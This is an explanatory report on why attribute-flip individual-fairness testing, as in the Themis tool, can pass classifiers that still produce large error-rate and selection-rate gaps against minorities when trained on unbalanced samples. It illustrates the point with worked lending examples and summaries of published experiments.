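# Why individual-fairness testing can miss group discrimination caused by unbalanced training samples

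## The two kinds of fairness and what an unbalanced sample is

Individual-fairness testing checks software that makes decisions about people, such as whom a bank should lend to. In its most common form, the tester changes an applicant's sex or race, leaves the rest of the application alone, and looks at whether the decision changes. A lender's classifier (the program that sorts applicants into "approve" and "refuse") can pass this test for every applicant and still refuse most of the minority applicants who would have repaid the loan. This can happen when the classifier is trained on records that come almost entirely from the majority.

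*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) pointed out the same possibility for text classifiers. A model could give the same output for every pair of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, yet predict correctly only in contexts where one of the groups usually appears.

### Notation and training

The notation follows Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*. X is the set of features a lender can see, such as income, savings and length of credit history. A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic on which the decision should not wrongly depend, and is kept separate from X. Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Nobody observes Y for the applicants a lender turns away, a serious problem in practice that we set aside for now. The classifier f takes X, and sometimes A, and returns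 a decision Ŷ, where 1 means approval.

To train a classifier, the lender collects n past cases with known outcomes and has a computer search a family of possible rules for the one with the lowest average error on those cases:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is the penalty for one decision. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the fraction of cases the rule gets wrong. Every case counts once in this average, and no term refers to groups. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the same goal as an expected loss over the distribution of the training data, which may differ from the population that later applies for loans.

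A *group-blind classifier* is one whose output does not depend on A when the other features are fixed, so f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and any two groups a and a′. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) uses essentially this definition. Wang, Hsu and colleagues give a simple example in *To Split or Not to Split* (2020), a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, using the same weights for everybody. They contrast it with "split" classifiers, which use separate weights for each group. Employers have a legal reason to prefer group-blind classifiers, since basing hiring decisions on a sensitive attribute can be illegal.

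Even when a classifier is blind to A, X can still contain traces of A. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal is a weak predictor of gender, but a whole browsing history can contain enough of them to predict it quite accurately. A group-blind classifier can therefore still treat two groups very differently.

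### Individual fairness, general and narrow

The general form of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar treatment. To make this exact they assume a metric d, which assigns any two people x and y a distance according to how much they differ for the task at hand. They also let the classifier decide partly at random, so that each person x faces a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

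D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. When there are only two outcomes, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one of them has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Applicants at distance 0 must face the same odds.

What the inequality requires depends almost entirely on d. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to capture how similar people truly are, conceded that in practice it would be society's best approximation, and argued that it should be public and open to dispute. The older moral principle behind it, that like cases should be treated alike, also leaves similarity undefined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, people who accept the principle still disagree about which similarities matter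 and why. The inequality also doesn't require accurate decisions, so a lender who decided every application by coin toss would satisfy it.

Software testers mostly use a narrower definition. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, require a program to give the same output for any two individuals who differ only in the sensitive characteristic. In their running example, a loan program reads an applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount. It is fair with respect to race if changing only the race never changes the output. This definition is practical because any mismatch between the two outputs counts as a failure, so the tester doesn't need a metric or need to know the right decision for anyone.

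*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) classes this requirement as a special case of the general one, because it covers only pairs with the same X and a different A. Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay, but one has a record of twenty years of mortgage payments and the other has a record of twenty years of rent paid on time. If d measures difference in creditworthiness, the distance between them is zero, so the general form requires the same treatment for both. The narrow form does not apply to them because their features differ.

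The difference between the general and narrow forms of individual fairness is easy to miss because the narrow form usually goes by the general form's name. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) says that similar individuals should receive similar outcomes, an idea it credits to Dwork and colleagues. It then compares pairs in which only the protected attribute changes, together with any feature that has to change along with it ("husband" becomes "wife"). Including those linked features changes who counts as a comparable person, which can matter a good deal. One of the paper's example programs decides whom to hire from college rank and years of experience. It never reads ethnicity, so changing ethnicity alone cannot alter a decision. But in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds five to a person's college rank. When Akash and colleagues let rank change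 with ethnicity, the same program gave 2,250 of 30,000 applicants a different decision.

### Two gaps between groups

Group fairness starts from a different comparison. It sets the totals for one group beside the totals for another, and no individual needs a counterpart. Suppose the lender from the opening paragraph has 1,000 applicants, with these results:

| | Majority (900 applicants) | Minority (100 applicants) |
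|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 486 | 12 |
| Would repay, refused | 54 | 48 |
| Would default, approved | 36 | 8 |
| Would default, refused | 324 | 32 |

The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between two groups in the share of members who get the favourable decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The lender approves 522 of the 900 majority applicants (58%) and 20 of the 100 minority applicants (20%), so the gap is 38 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity or statistical parity.

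The *error-rate gap* is the difference between groups in how often the classifier is wrong. Among all applicants, the lender misclassifies 90 of 900 in the majority (10%) and 56 of 100 in the minority (56%), a gap of 46 points. Among applicants who deserve the favourable decision, it refuses 54 of 540 in the majority (10%) and 48 of 60 in the minority (80%), a gap of 70 points. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity when this second gap, the difference in P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) between groups, is zero. The lender is right about 85.4% of all 1,000 applicants, so someone who saw only its overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect a problem.

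An error rate depends on which people it counts, so two groups can have similar overall error rates but differ widely in one kind of error. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, does not base its predictions on race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants.

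The selection-rate gap and the error-rate gap can also differ from each other. The table is simplified so that 60% of each group would repay. A perfect lender would therefore approve 60% of each, and the whole selection-rate gap comes from mistakes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A classifier that made no mistakes on those records would have a selection-rate gap of 20 points and no error-rate gap. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a case in the other direction, where a lender approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of the other group with the most savings. The selection rates match, but the lender treats the two groups by different rules. Changing the race on individual applications would expose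 that lender, which is a fair argument for having the narrow test.

The cause of either gap can't be determined from the gap alone. When the groups differ in the share of members who would repay, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, as Barocas and colleagues note, so a gap does not prove careless training. The counts still provide information that comparisons of altered applications usually leave out. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that tests that change only sensitive attributes typically report that individual violations exist, without quantifying disparities between groups.

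This report uses *group discrimination* for either gap when it disadvantages one group, and names the particular gap where the two give different results. Galhotra and colleagues use the phrase only for the selection-rate gap, but the harm in the lender's case consists mostly of errors. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* reserves "discrimination" for treatment that systematically imposes a disadvantage on one social group relative to others. A section near the end discusses whether a gap that nobody intended should be called discrimination.

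### What counts as an unbalanced sample

People use "imbalance" for at least three conditions of a training set. One is a shortage of examples from a minority group, which can happen even with flawless sampling. Suresh and Guttag observe that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a model trained on a representative sample will still probably be less robust for that group. In a Federal Reserve dataset of credit scores from 2003, for example, 133,165 of the 174,047 people were white, 18,274 were Black and 7,906 were Asian.

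Another condition is that the minority makes up a smaller share of the sample than of the population. Data from smartphone apps can under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse on pictures from under-represented countries in several categories, including "bridegroom". A low share often comes with a low number, but not always. A dataset of ten million records could have half as many minority members as a proportional sample would and still include hundreds of thousands of them.

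The remaining condition is that the favourable outcome is more common in one group's records than in the other's. This difference in labels is independent of group size, as two standard datasets show. Ceccon and colleagues report that 89% of the records in the Folktables employment data belong to the white group, yet the employment rates are fairly close, at 57% and 50%. When the Adult data is split by marital status, the groups are almost equal in size, but 45% of the married people have the higher income, compared with only 7% of the unmarried.

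From here on, an *unbalanced sample* means a training set with far fewer examples of one group than of another, whether or not this matches the population. The term covers both a small number of examples and a small share of the training set. It excludes differences in the labels except where they complicate the analysis, which they often do. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines "attribute imbalance" (too few examples of a group) separately from "class imbalance" (too few examples of a label), but finds both in several of the twelve datasets it examines. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the smallest combination of group and label has 506 of the 167,093 training images.

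The distinction matters when repairing a classifier. Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, so she adds pictures of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that rates few women as suitable job candidates. He also adds more examples of women, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings used in place of actual qualification, and the new examples come with the same kind of ratings.

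Ceccon and colleagues removed growing portions of the disadvantaged group from training sets, up to all of it, while keeping the group in the test data. They found that under-representation by itself led to less discrimination than the literature usually claims, and that biased labels combined with features that reveal group membership could matter far more. Barocas and colleagues point out that if two groups were alike in every way relevant to the task, extra data from one would benefit both equally. A shortage of minority records does harm when the groups differ in a way that matters for the prediction, and the amount of harm depends on what that difference is.

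## How training on an unbalanced sample produces a classifier that fails the minority

Training picks the rule with the lowest average error over all the past cases, and a small group has little effect on that average. To see how little, sort the n cases by group. Write n_g for the number of cases from group g, and R_g(f) for the average error of rule f on those cases alone. The average that the computer minimises is then

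R(f) = Σ (n_g / n) × R_g(f)

so each group's error counts in proportion to the group's share of the sample. Suppose a minority supplies 5% of the records and a lender is comparing two rules. If one rule is better for the majority by a single percentage point, the other has to be better for the minority by more than 19 points to win. With a 1% minority, it would have to be better by more than 99 points.

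Many classifiers learn in small steps instead of by comparing finished rules. At each step, the computer uses the gradient (the slope of the average loss) to change the model's weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that scores students' answers, shows that each group's contribution to the gradient is also proportional to its share of the sample. In the paper's dataset, high-scoring English-language learners gave about 3.76% of the learners' responses and less than 1% of all responses. A scoring model could misjudge nearly all of these responses with little effect on its average loss.

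The harm is greater when the two groups need different rules. An early essay on the problem, *How big data is unfair* (2014), gives the example of a social network that sorts user names into real and fake. Among white American men, a short, common name suggests a real person, but in some ethnic groups many real people have rare names. A classifier with a 5% overall error rate could be wrong about half of the names from those groups and right about all the others.

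### A worked example

Suppose a lender sees only one feature, x, which is 1 if the applicant has a formal credit record and 0 if not. Most people in the majority group borrow from banks, so for them a missing record is a warning sign. Many people in the minority group reliably pay rent and repay informal loans, but neither produces a formal record. The numbers below are separate from those in the earlier lending table.

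| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Have a formal record (x = 1) | 60% | 20% |
| Would repay, among those with a record | 90% | 90% |
| Would repay, among those without one | 20% | 70% |
| Would repay, whole group | 62% | 74% |

The lender trains a group-blind classifier on 10,000 past cases, 9,500 from the majority and 500 from the minority. Among people with a formal record, 90% repaid in both groups, so approving them is the best decision. The people without a record include 3,800 from the majority, of whom 760 repaid, and 400 from the minority, of whom 280 repaid. Together, 1,040 of these 4,200 people repaid, or about 25%. Because the classifier can't tell the groups apart, it has to treat all 4,200 alike. Refusing them produces 1,040 errors and approving them produces 3,160, so the classifier learns to approve only applicants with a formal record.

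The rule works fairly well for the majority. It wrongly refuses 8% of the group (40% have no record, and 20% of those would repay) and wrongly approves another 6%, for an error rate of 14%. In the minority, it wrongly refuses 56% of the group and wrongly approves 2%, for an error rate of 58%. The next table compares this rule with the only other relevant one, approving everybody.

| | Majority | Minority | Average, 95/5 sample |
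|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve only x = 1** | | | |
| Approved | 60% | 20% | 58% |
| Wrong decisions | 14% | 58% | 16.2% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 87% | 24% | 83% |
| **Approve everyone** | | | |
| Approved | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong decisions | 38% | 26% | 37.4% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So the classifier rejects about three quarters of the minority applicants who would have repaid, even though the minority is the better credit risk. Nobody recorded a false outcome or set out to disfavour anyone. The classifier does not use the group attribute A, so switching an applicant's group would not change any decision.

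More records of the same kind wouldn't help. With ten million cases in the same proportions, repayment among people without a record would still be about 25%, and the lender would only have a more precise estimate of it. In this example, the rule that training produces depends on the minority's share of the sample, π. The average error of the "record only" rule is 0.14 + 0.44π, while that of approving everyone is 0.38 − 0.12π. The two are equal at π = 3/7, or about 43%. At any share below that, training produces the "record only" rule, so raising the minority's share from 5% to 40% would not improve the classifier.

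In this example, balancing the training sample removes the minority's disadvantage but makes decisions much less accurate for the majority. The classifier starts approving everyone once the minority's share of the sample passes 43%. In a 50/50 sample, 53% of the people without a record repaid, so it approves them too. The minority's error rate falls from 58% to 26%, but the majority's rises from 14% to 38% because the lender now gives loans to everyone who will default. If 95% of real applicants still belong to the majority, the lender's overall error rate more than doubles, from 16.2% to 37.4%.

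A rule that used A would do better than either. It would approve every minority applicant and only those majority applicants with a record, with error rates of 26% and 14% respectively. But it would treat two people without a record differently because of their group, which an attribute-flip test is designed to detect and the law sometimes forbids.

### What one shared rule can cost

*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example than the credit one. A feature x₁ predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. The outcome is positive in the majority whenever x₁ is above zero, and in the minority whenever x₁ is below zero. The most accurate linear rule that ignores group membership follows the majority's pattern, so it classifies every member of the majority correctly and every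 member of the minority incorrectly.

Giving a linear classifier the group as an extra feature doesn't solve this problem. Such a classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so knowing the group only raises or lowers everybody's total in that group by a fixed amount. The weight on x₁ stays the same for both groups, and one of them needs it to be positive while the other needs it to be negative. No linear rule can beat a coin toss in both groups at once. (In the credit example a fixed bonus for minority applicants would be enough, because a record is a good sign in both groups.)

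To measure how much a shared rule can cost, Dwork and colleagues compare two classifiers from the same family, such as all linear rules. One is the best single rule for everybody and the other uses the best separate rule for each group. The "cost of coupling" is the largest difference in average loss between the two that any population could produce:

cost = max over populations of [ lowest loss with one rule − lowest loss with separate rules ]

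This cost is provably at least 1/4 for linear regression with squared error, for linear classifiers, and for decision trees with a limited number of branches, even if the shared rule can use the group as a feature.

If replacing separate rules with the best shared rule can raise the total loss by φ, there is some population in which every shared rule leaves at least one group worse off by φ or more than it would be under another rule from the same family. This is because the total loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so if separate rules reduce it by φ, they must reduce at least one group's loss by φ or more.

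A bound of this kind describes the worst possible population, so it doesn't show how often real data look like that. Average error can also understate the effect on a small group. In the credit example with a 95/5 sample, separate rules would lower the lender's overall error by only 1.6 points, from 16.2% to 14.6%, but would lower the minority's error by 32 points. A lender who looked only at overall error could reasonably decide that separate rules weren't worth the trouble.

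The evidence on whether separate classifiers for each group help in practice is mixed. Dwork and colleagues tried them on 47 public datasets and found that they improved performance on many and reduced it much less often. However, the data had no real sensitive attributes, so they used the first two-valued feature as a stand-in for the group. In a preliminary test on real groups, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, found that separate classifiers raised the error in every group. Each classifier had fewer records to learn from because it used only its own group's.

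### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a way to separate the causes of an error-rate gap, which also indicates which remedy has a chance of working. Imagine that the lender could draw many training sets of the same size and train a classifier on each. For an applicant with given features and a given group, take the majority vote of all these classifiers and call it the main prediction. Compare it with the optimal prediction, the best anyone could make from the applicant's features and group. The classifier's errors then have three components:

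- **Noise** is how often even the optimal prediction turns out wrong, because people with identical features can have different outcomes.
- **Bias** is the loss from a main prediction that differs from the optimal one. It has nothing to do with prejudice. It usually means that the chosen family of rules is too simple to fit the group.
- **Variance** is how much the individual classifiers differ from the main prediction, depending on which records happened to be in the training set.

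With N, B and V for the group averages of these components, the expected error-rate gap between groups 0 and 1 is

| (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

where the outer bars mean that the sign is ignored.

A simple way to apply this to the credit example is to compare each group's error with the lowest error possible from x. That minimum is 14% for the majority and 26% for the minority, whose outcomes are harder to predict from a credit record. The actual errors are 14% and 58%. So 12 points of the 44-point gap reflect noise, and the other 32 come from the shared rule, which is bias. (The formula for yes-or-no decisions divides up the 58% differently, although the total is the same. It counts noise as negative wherever the main prediction is wrong, since an unexpected outcome then makes the prediction right.)

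With 10,000 records, variance has almost no effect in the example. It would matter if the lender trained a separate rule for the minority on a small sample. A sample of 100 people with a 5% minority contains about four minority members without a record. Although 70% of such people repay, there is a 35% chance that two or fewer of the four repaid, which would give the lender no reason to approve others like them. With 40 such people, the chance that half or fewer repaid is below 1%.

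More data drawn in the same way cures only the variance. Chen and colleagues show this with learning curves, which plot a group's error against the number of its records, n_a. They fit each curve with

error = α × n_a^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as records accumulate. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as many records cut it in half. The constant δ contains the noise and whatever bias would remain with unlimited data, so more records don't reduce it. To reduce the bias, the lender needs a more flexible family of rules or permission to use A, and to reduce the noise, it needs new information about applicants. In the credit example, a record of rent payments might reduce both, by separating reliable applicants from unreliable ones and by removing much of the need to know anyone's group. Changing the mix of the sample, by contrast, can move bias from one group to the other, as happened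 at 43%.

Chen and colleagues tried this analysis on three real prediction tasks. In the Adult income data, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of 32,561 records with gender left out. It labelled 44.8% of high-earning women as low earners, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in this error rate by 40%, so much of it had been variance. Their curves suggested that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The classifier also labelled 11.1% of low-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of low-earning women, a gap of about 8 points that would hardly change with more data.

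They then looked for the group with the largest gap. Among executives and managers, the classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. They suggest this may be because the available features explain more of male managers' pay than of female managers' pay. If so, a finer breakdown of managerial jobs would help more than extra records.

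In the second task, predicting deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, group size was a poor predictor of accuracy. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. Patients categorized as "Other", 14.8% of the sample, had the highest. Some gaps shrank as the training set grew, while others were concentrated in particular illnesses. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

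The error gap in the third task, predicting book ratings from the text of reviews, came closest to being explained by a shortage of records alone. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might eliminate the difference.

The kind of model also affects which component matters most. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that a large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly in every group. A gap between groups then can't be detected from training error, and the gap on new images comes almost entirely from differences in variance. In simple models on tabular data, such as the one in the credit example, noise and bias dominate instead. For large image classifiers, a shortage of varied minority examples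 is a more plausible cause of the gap, and adding such examples is a more promising remedy.

### When imbalance does no harm

Imbalance has no effect on the rule if two conditions hold. The features must have the same relation to the outcome in both groups, and the sample must contain enough records to learn that relation. In symbols, the first condition is

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b) for every x

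If both groups repay at the same rate at each x, the pooled sample has that rate too, whether the minority supplies 5% of the records or half of them. The second condition matters most for people whose features are rare in the majority. If nearly everyone with a certain work history belongs to the minority, even a large number of majority records provides little information about such people.

Suppose that in the credit example only 20% of the minority members without a record would repay, the same share as in the majority. Approving only people with a record is then the best rule for each group separately, so rebalancing the sample would change neither the rule nor the gaps it produces. The lender would still approve 60% of the majority and 20% of the minority. Among people who would repay, it would approve 87% of the majority and 53% of the minority.

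*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a closely related condition for medical images. It divides an image's features into those that the illness causes and those that the sensitive attribute causes, such as skin pigmentation around a lesion. Imbalance has little effect if the second kind adds nothing to the prediction once the first kind is known. The paper describes three ways this condition can fail: the same illness can look different in different groups, it can be more common in one of them, or doctors can label it differently.

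The credit example has two of these problems. Creditworthiness shows up differently in the two groups. Among people who would repay, 87% of the majority have a formal record, compared with 24% of the minority. Repayment is also more common in the minority. The third problem is absent because the labels are accurate.

A flexible enough classifier could learn both groups' patterns, even without A, if X contained enough traces of group membership. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes this point about medical models but adds that it often doesn't happen in practice. Models tend to learn some kinds of pattern more readily than others, developers add penalties that discourage complicated rules, and training proceeds by small local improvements. All three push the model towards the pattern that suits the majority.

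In practice, groups are usually neither identical nor completely different, and then the majority's records are useful up to a point. Dwork and colleagues work out where that point lies for a lender that trains a separate rule for a minority but wants to borrow some information from the majority. Let Δ be a limit on how differently the two groups rank the candidate rules. If one rule beats another by 10 points in the majority and by 4 points in the minority, for example, Δ must be at least 0.06. In their error bound, the best choice is to ignore the majority's records once the number of minority records reaches

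(2 / Δ²) × log(2|C| / δ)

where |C| is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Below that number, the majority's records are still worth including at a reduced weight. If the groups are twice as similar, so that Δ is half as large, it takes four times as many minority records before the majority's become useless.

### Experiments that changed the mix

If harm depends on how the groups differ, changing a group's share of the training set should matter a lot in some cases and not at all in others. Earlier studies did disagree. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) reported that simple rebalancing greatly improved results for the worst-off groups, while Weng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on women's medical images sometimes stayed the same or even fell as women's share of the training images rose.

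Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the disagreement in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They trained models on a random part of each of four datasets, then retrained the last layer on training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. According to their fitted lines, this increased the group's accuracy by 0 to 14 percentage points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether the retraining data contained only older patients or none, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included no images from that source.

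A simple experiment with handwritten digits suggests a possible cause of this. A model was trained to classify red and green digits as odd or even. The proportion of red digits in the training set made almost no difference to accuracy, because colour is irrelevant to the task. But accuracy on digits below five fell sharply as their share of the training set fell, because training on 7s as odd doesn't help the model classify a 2 as even.

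Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups benefit from a larger share of the training data: the groups were rare in the original data, the model initially did badly on them, or their outcomes were unevenly distributed. None predicted the results consistently. A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the model's internal representation, the numbers the network computes from an input just before making its decision. They measured this by total variation distance, the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any one event. It is 0 if the groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

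They also proved a limit on the effect. Suppose this distance is at most ε when people with the same outcome are compared across groups. If two models share the same representation but their last layers were trained on different mixes of the groups, their accuracy on either group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. In the credit example, the representation is x itself. Among people who would repay, 87% of the majority and 24% of the minority have a record, a distance of 0.63. This puts the limit above 1, so it rules nothing out, which is consistent with the 32-point change in the minority's error when the rule switches.

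Alloula and colleagues mostly found small effects for the sensitive attributes people usually worry about. When they adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference, while balancing by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised the average accuracy of the groups by about 3 points. These results probably understate the effect of leaving a group out of training entirely, since their main experiments began with models already trained on data from every group. When they trained models from scratch, the effects on loss were up to ten times as steep, and the distance between groups still predicted them.

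For *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues trained image classifiers on seven mixes of men and women, from all male to all female, each with about 3,500 images. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of each sex and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. The standard model did much better on men when men supplied 95% or 100% of the training images. It did about equally well on both sexes when the sample was balanced and when women supplied 95%. Making up only 5% of the sample therefore put women at a disadvantage but not men.

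Age followed a different pattern, with the youngest patients getting the most accurate results from all three training samples that Raumanns and colleagues compared. One sample was weighted towards younger patients, one was balanced, and in the third 35% of patients were over 80 and only 5% were 50 or younger. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin, which would be a difference in noise that rebalancing can't remove. They ran no significance tests because they had so few repetitions. The sex gaps were also smaller on one of the two outside datasets. An earlier study by Sies and colleagues found no sex gap in a commercial classifier trained mostly on men. Raumanns and colleagues think the size of that classifier's training set, over 150,000 images, may explain why its results differed from theirs. If they are right,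 much of the sex gap in their own models was due to variance.

A 50/50 sample isn't always the fairest. In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) called a task harder for a group if a model trained on equal numbers from each group did worse on that group. In simulated data, they made the task harder for women by mislabelling a growing share of women's records. As that share rose, samples with more women than men produced both the smallest gap between men and women and the highest overall accuracy. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair was harder to recognise in photographs of men. A sample with 80% men reduced the gap by 3.4 points compared with an even split, and slightly improved overall accuracy. For chest X-rays, the best mix was 60% women, but the gap was small even with a balanced sample, so that result is weaker evidence.

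The credit example may also explain why Ceccon and colleagues found that removing a disadvantaged group from the training data often does less harm than expected. In the example, training yields the same rule at every minority share below 43%, so a lender who deletes a 5% minority from the data ends up with the same rule, which was already failing the minority. In three of their seven datasets, the disadvantaged group made up less than a fifth of the records, so the majority may already have determined the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group supplied 40% or more of the records in other datasets. There, the two groups seem more likely to have needed similar rules.

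In all of these experiments, extra records could come from the same source as the originals. Hospitals and lenders often can't get more of their own records and have to use data from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and checked the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients in the category "Other".

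Tan and colleagues found no significant relation between the change in a group's share of the training data and the change in its accuracy. Choosing the source with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients were most similar, didn't reliably improve the group's accuracy either. However, each test set had only 400 patients, so a group that made up 5% of them would have about 20, too few to detect a modest improvement.

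A group's accuracy did correlate with its "mean discrepancy", the difference between the predicted and actual shares of the group with the outcome. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a group's error rate can't be lower than its mean discrepancy. In the credit example, the classifier in effect predicts that 20% of the minority would repay when 74% would, so it must be wrong about at least 54% of them. For the majority, it predicts 60% when 62% would repay, so its minimum error rate is 2%. Tan and colleagues got the best results for their patient groups by adding data and correcting the model's predicted probabilities after training.

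## How the attribute-flip test works and which part of a group gap it leaves out

In 2017 Galhotra and colleagues released Themis, a tool that automates the attribute-flip test, in which only the sensitive attribute changes. Most later tools keep its definition of a failure. The test can be done by hand on the credit-record classifier from the previous section, which gets a perfect score despite making many mistakes about the minority.

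### How Themis runs a test

The tester gives Themis the program and an input schema, which lists every field the program reads and the values each field can take. According to Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, the tool handles only categories, so a number such as income has to go into brackets. The tester also chooses the sensitive attribute, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

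1. It draws an input at random, giving every permitted value of every field the same chance.
2. It runs the program on that input and stores the output, so that it never has to run the same input twice.
3. It changes the sensitive attribute to each of its other values in turn, leaves every other field alone, and runs the program again.
4. As soon as one of these outputs differs from the original, it counts the input as a discriminatory instance and draws a new one.
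5. It stops when it has tried a minimum number of inputs and the margin of error is below the tester's limit.

The result is the *causal discrimination score*, the share p of tested inputs that are discriminatory instances. After r inputs, the margin of error is

z* × √( p(1 − p) / r )

where z* depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. For a margin of 5 percentage points at that level, Themis needs 664 inputs if half of them are discriminatory instances and 239 if a tenth are.

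The stopping rule overstates certainty when sampling finds no discriminatory instances. In that case p is zero and the formula gives a margin of zero, so Themis stops as soon as it reaches the minimum number of inputs. But after 100 inputs with no discriminatory instances, their true share could still be as high as 4.5% at 99% confidence. A sampled score of zero is therefore good evidence that discriminatory instances are uncommon, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

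Themis can also flip several attributes together. This never lowers the score, because any input that fails when sex changes also fails when sex or race may change. Once a set of attributes scores above the tester's limit, Themis therefore skips every larger set that contains it. Galhotra and colleagues found that this reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by an average factor of 148. Flipping attributes together can also make some high scores less alarming than they look. One ordinary classifier trained on the Adult income data scored 0.05% for race but 98.1% for race and country of birth together. Adult distinguishes five races and 42 countries, so each input has 209 altered versions, and it counts towards the score if any one of them changes the output.

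### Why it needs no correct answers

In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. Finding one is often the hardest part of testing, because someone must work out the right answer for each input. Themis avoids this problem by comparing the program's outputs with each other. It relies on a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* lists tests of language, vision and speech software that use the same idea.

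This lets a lender test its classifier on any number of invented applicants.

The drawback is that the test never uses the true outcome Y, so the score can't depend on whether any decision is correct. If 70% of the people in the minority without a formal record would repay, as in the original example, the credit-record classifier misclassifies 58% of the group. If only 20% of those people would repay, it misclassifies 18%. Themis would run the same inputs, get the same outputs and report the same score in both cases. A program that refused every applicant would also get a perfect score.

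### Discrimination that cancels out in the totals

The attribute-flip test finds unequal treatment that a comparison of group totals can miss. Angell and colleagues demonstrate Themis on a small loan program that treats imaginary races differently. Green and orange applicants get a loan if they earn more than $50,000. Everybody else gets one if they earn either $50,000 or less, or more than $100,000. If the three income brackets are equally common, every race gets loans in two brackets out of three, so the selection rates are identical. But for anyone earning up to $100,000, changing their race can reverse the decision. These applicants make up two thirds of all inputs, close to the 66.9% that Themis measured.

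Trained classifiers can behave in a similar way. Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 of them, built from the Adult data and a German dataset of credit ratings. Twelve came from earlier research that had tried to remove discrimination. One of these, a decision tree that its designers had modified to avoid discriminating by gender, had a group score of 0.52% but a causal discrimination score of 11.27%. The group score is the largest difference in selection rates between groups, measured on Themis's own random inputs.

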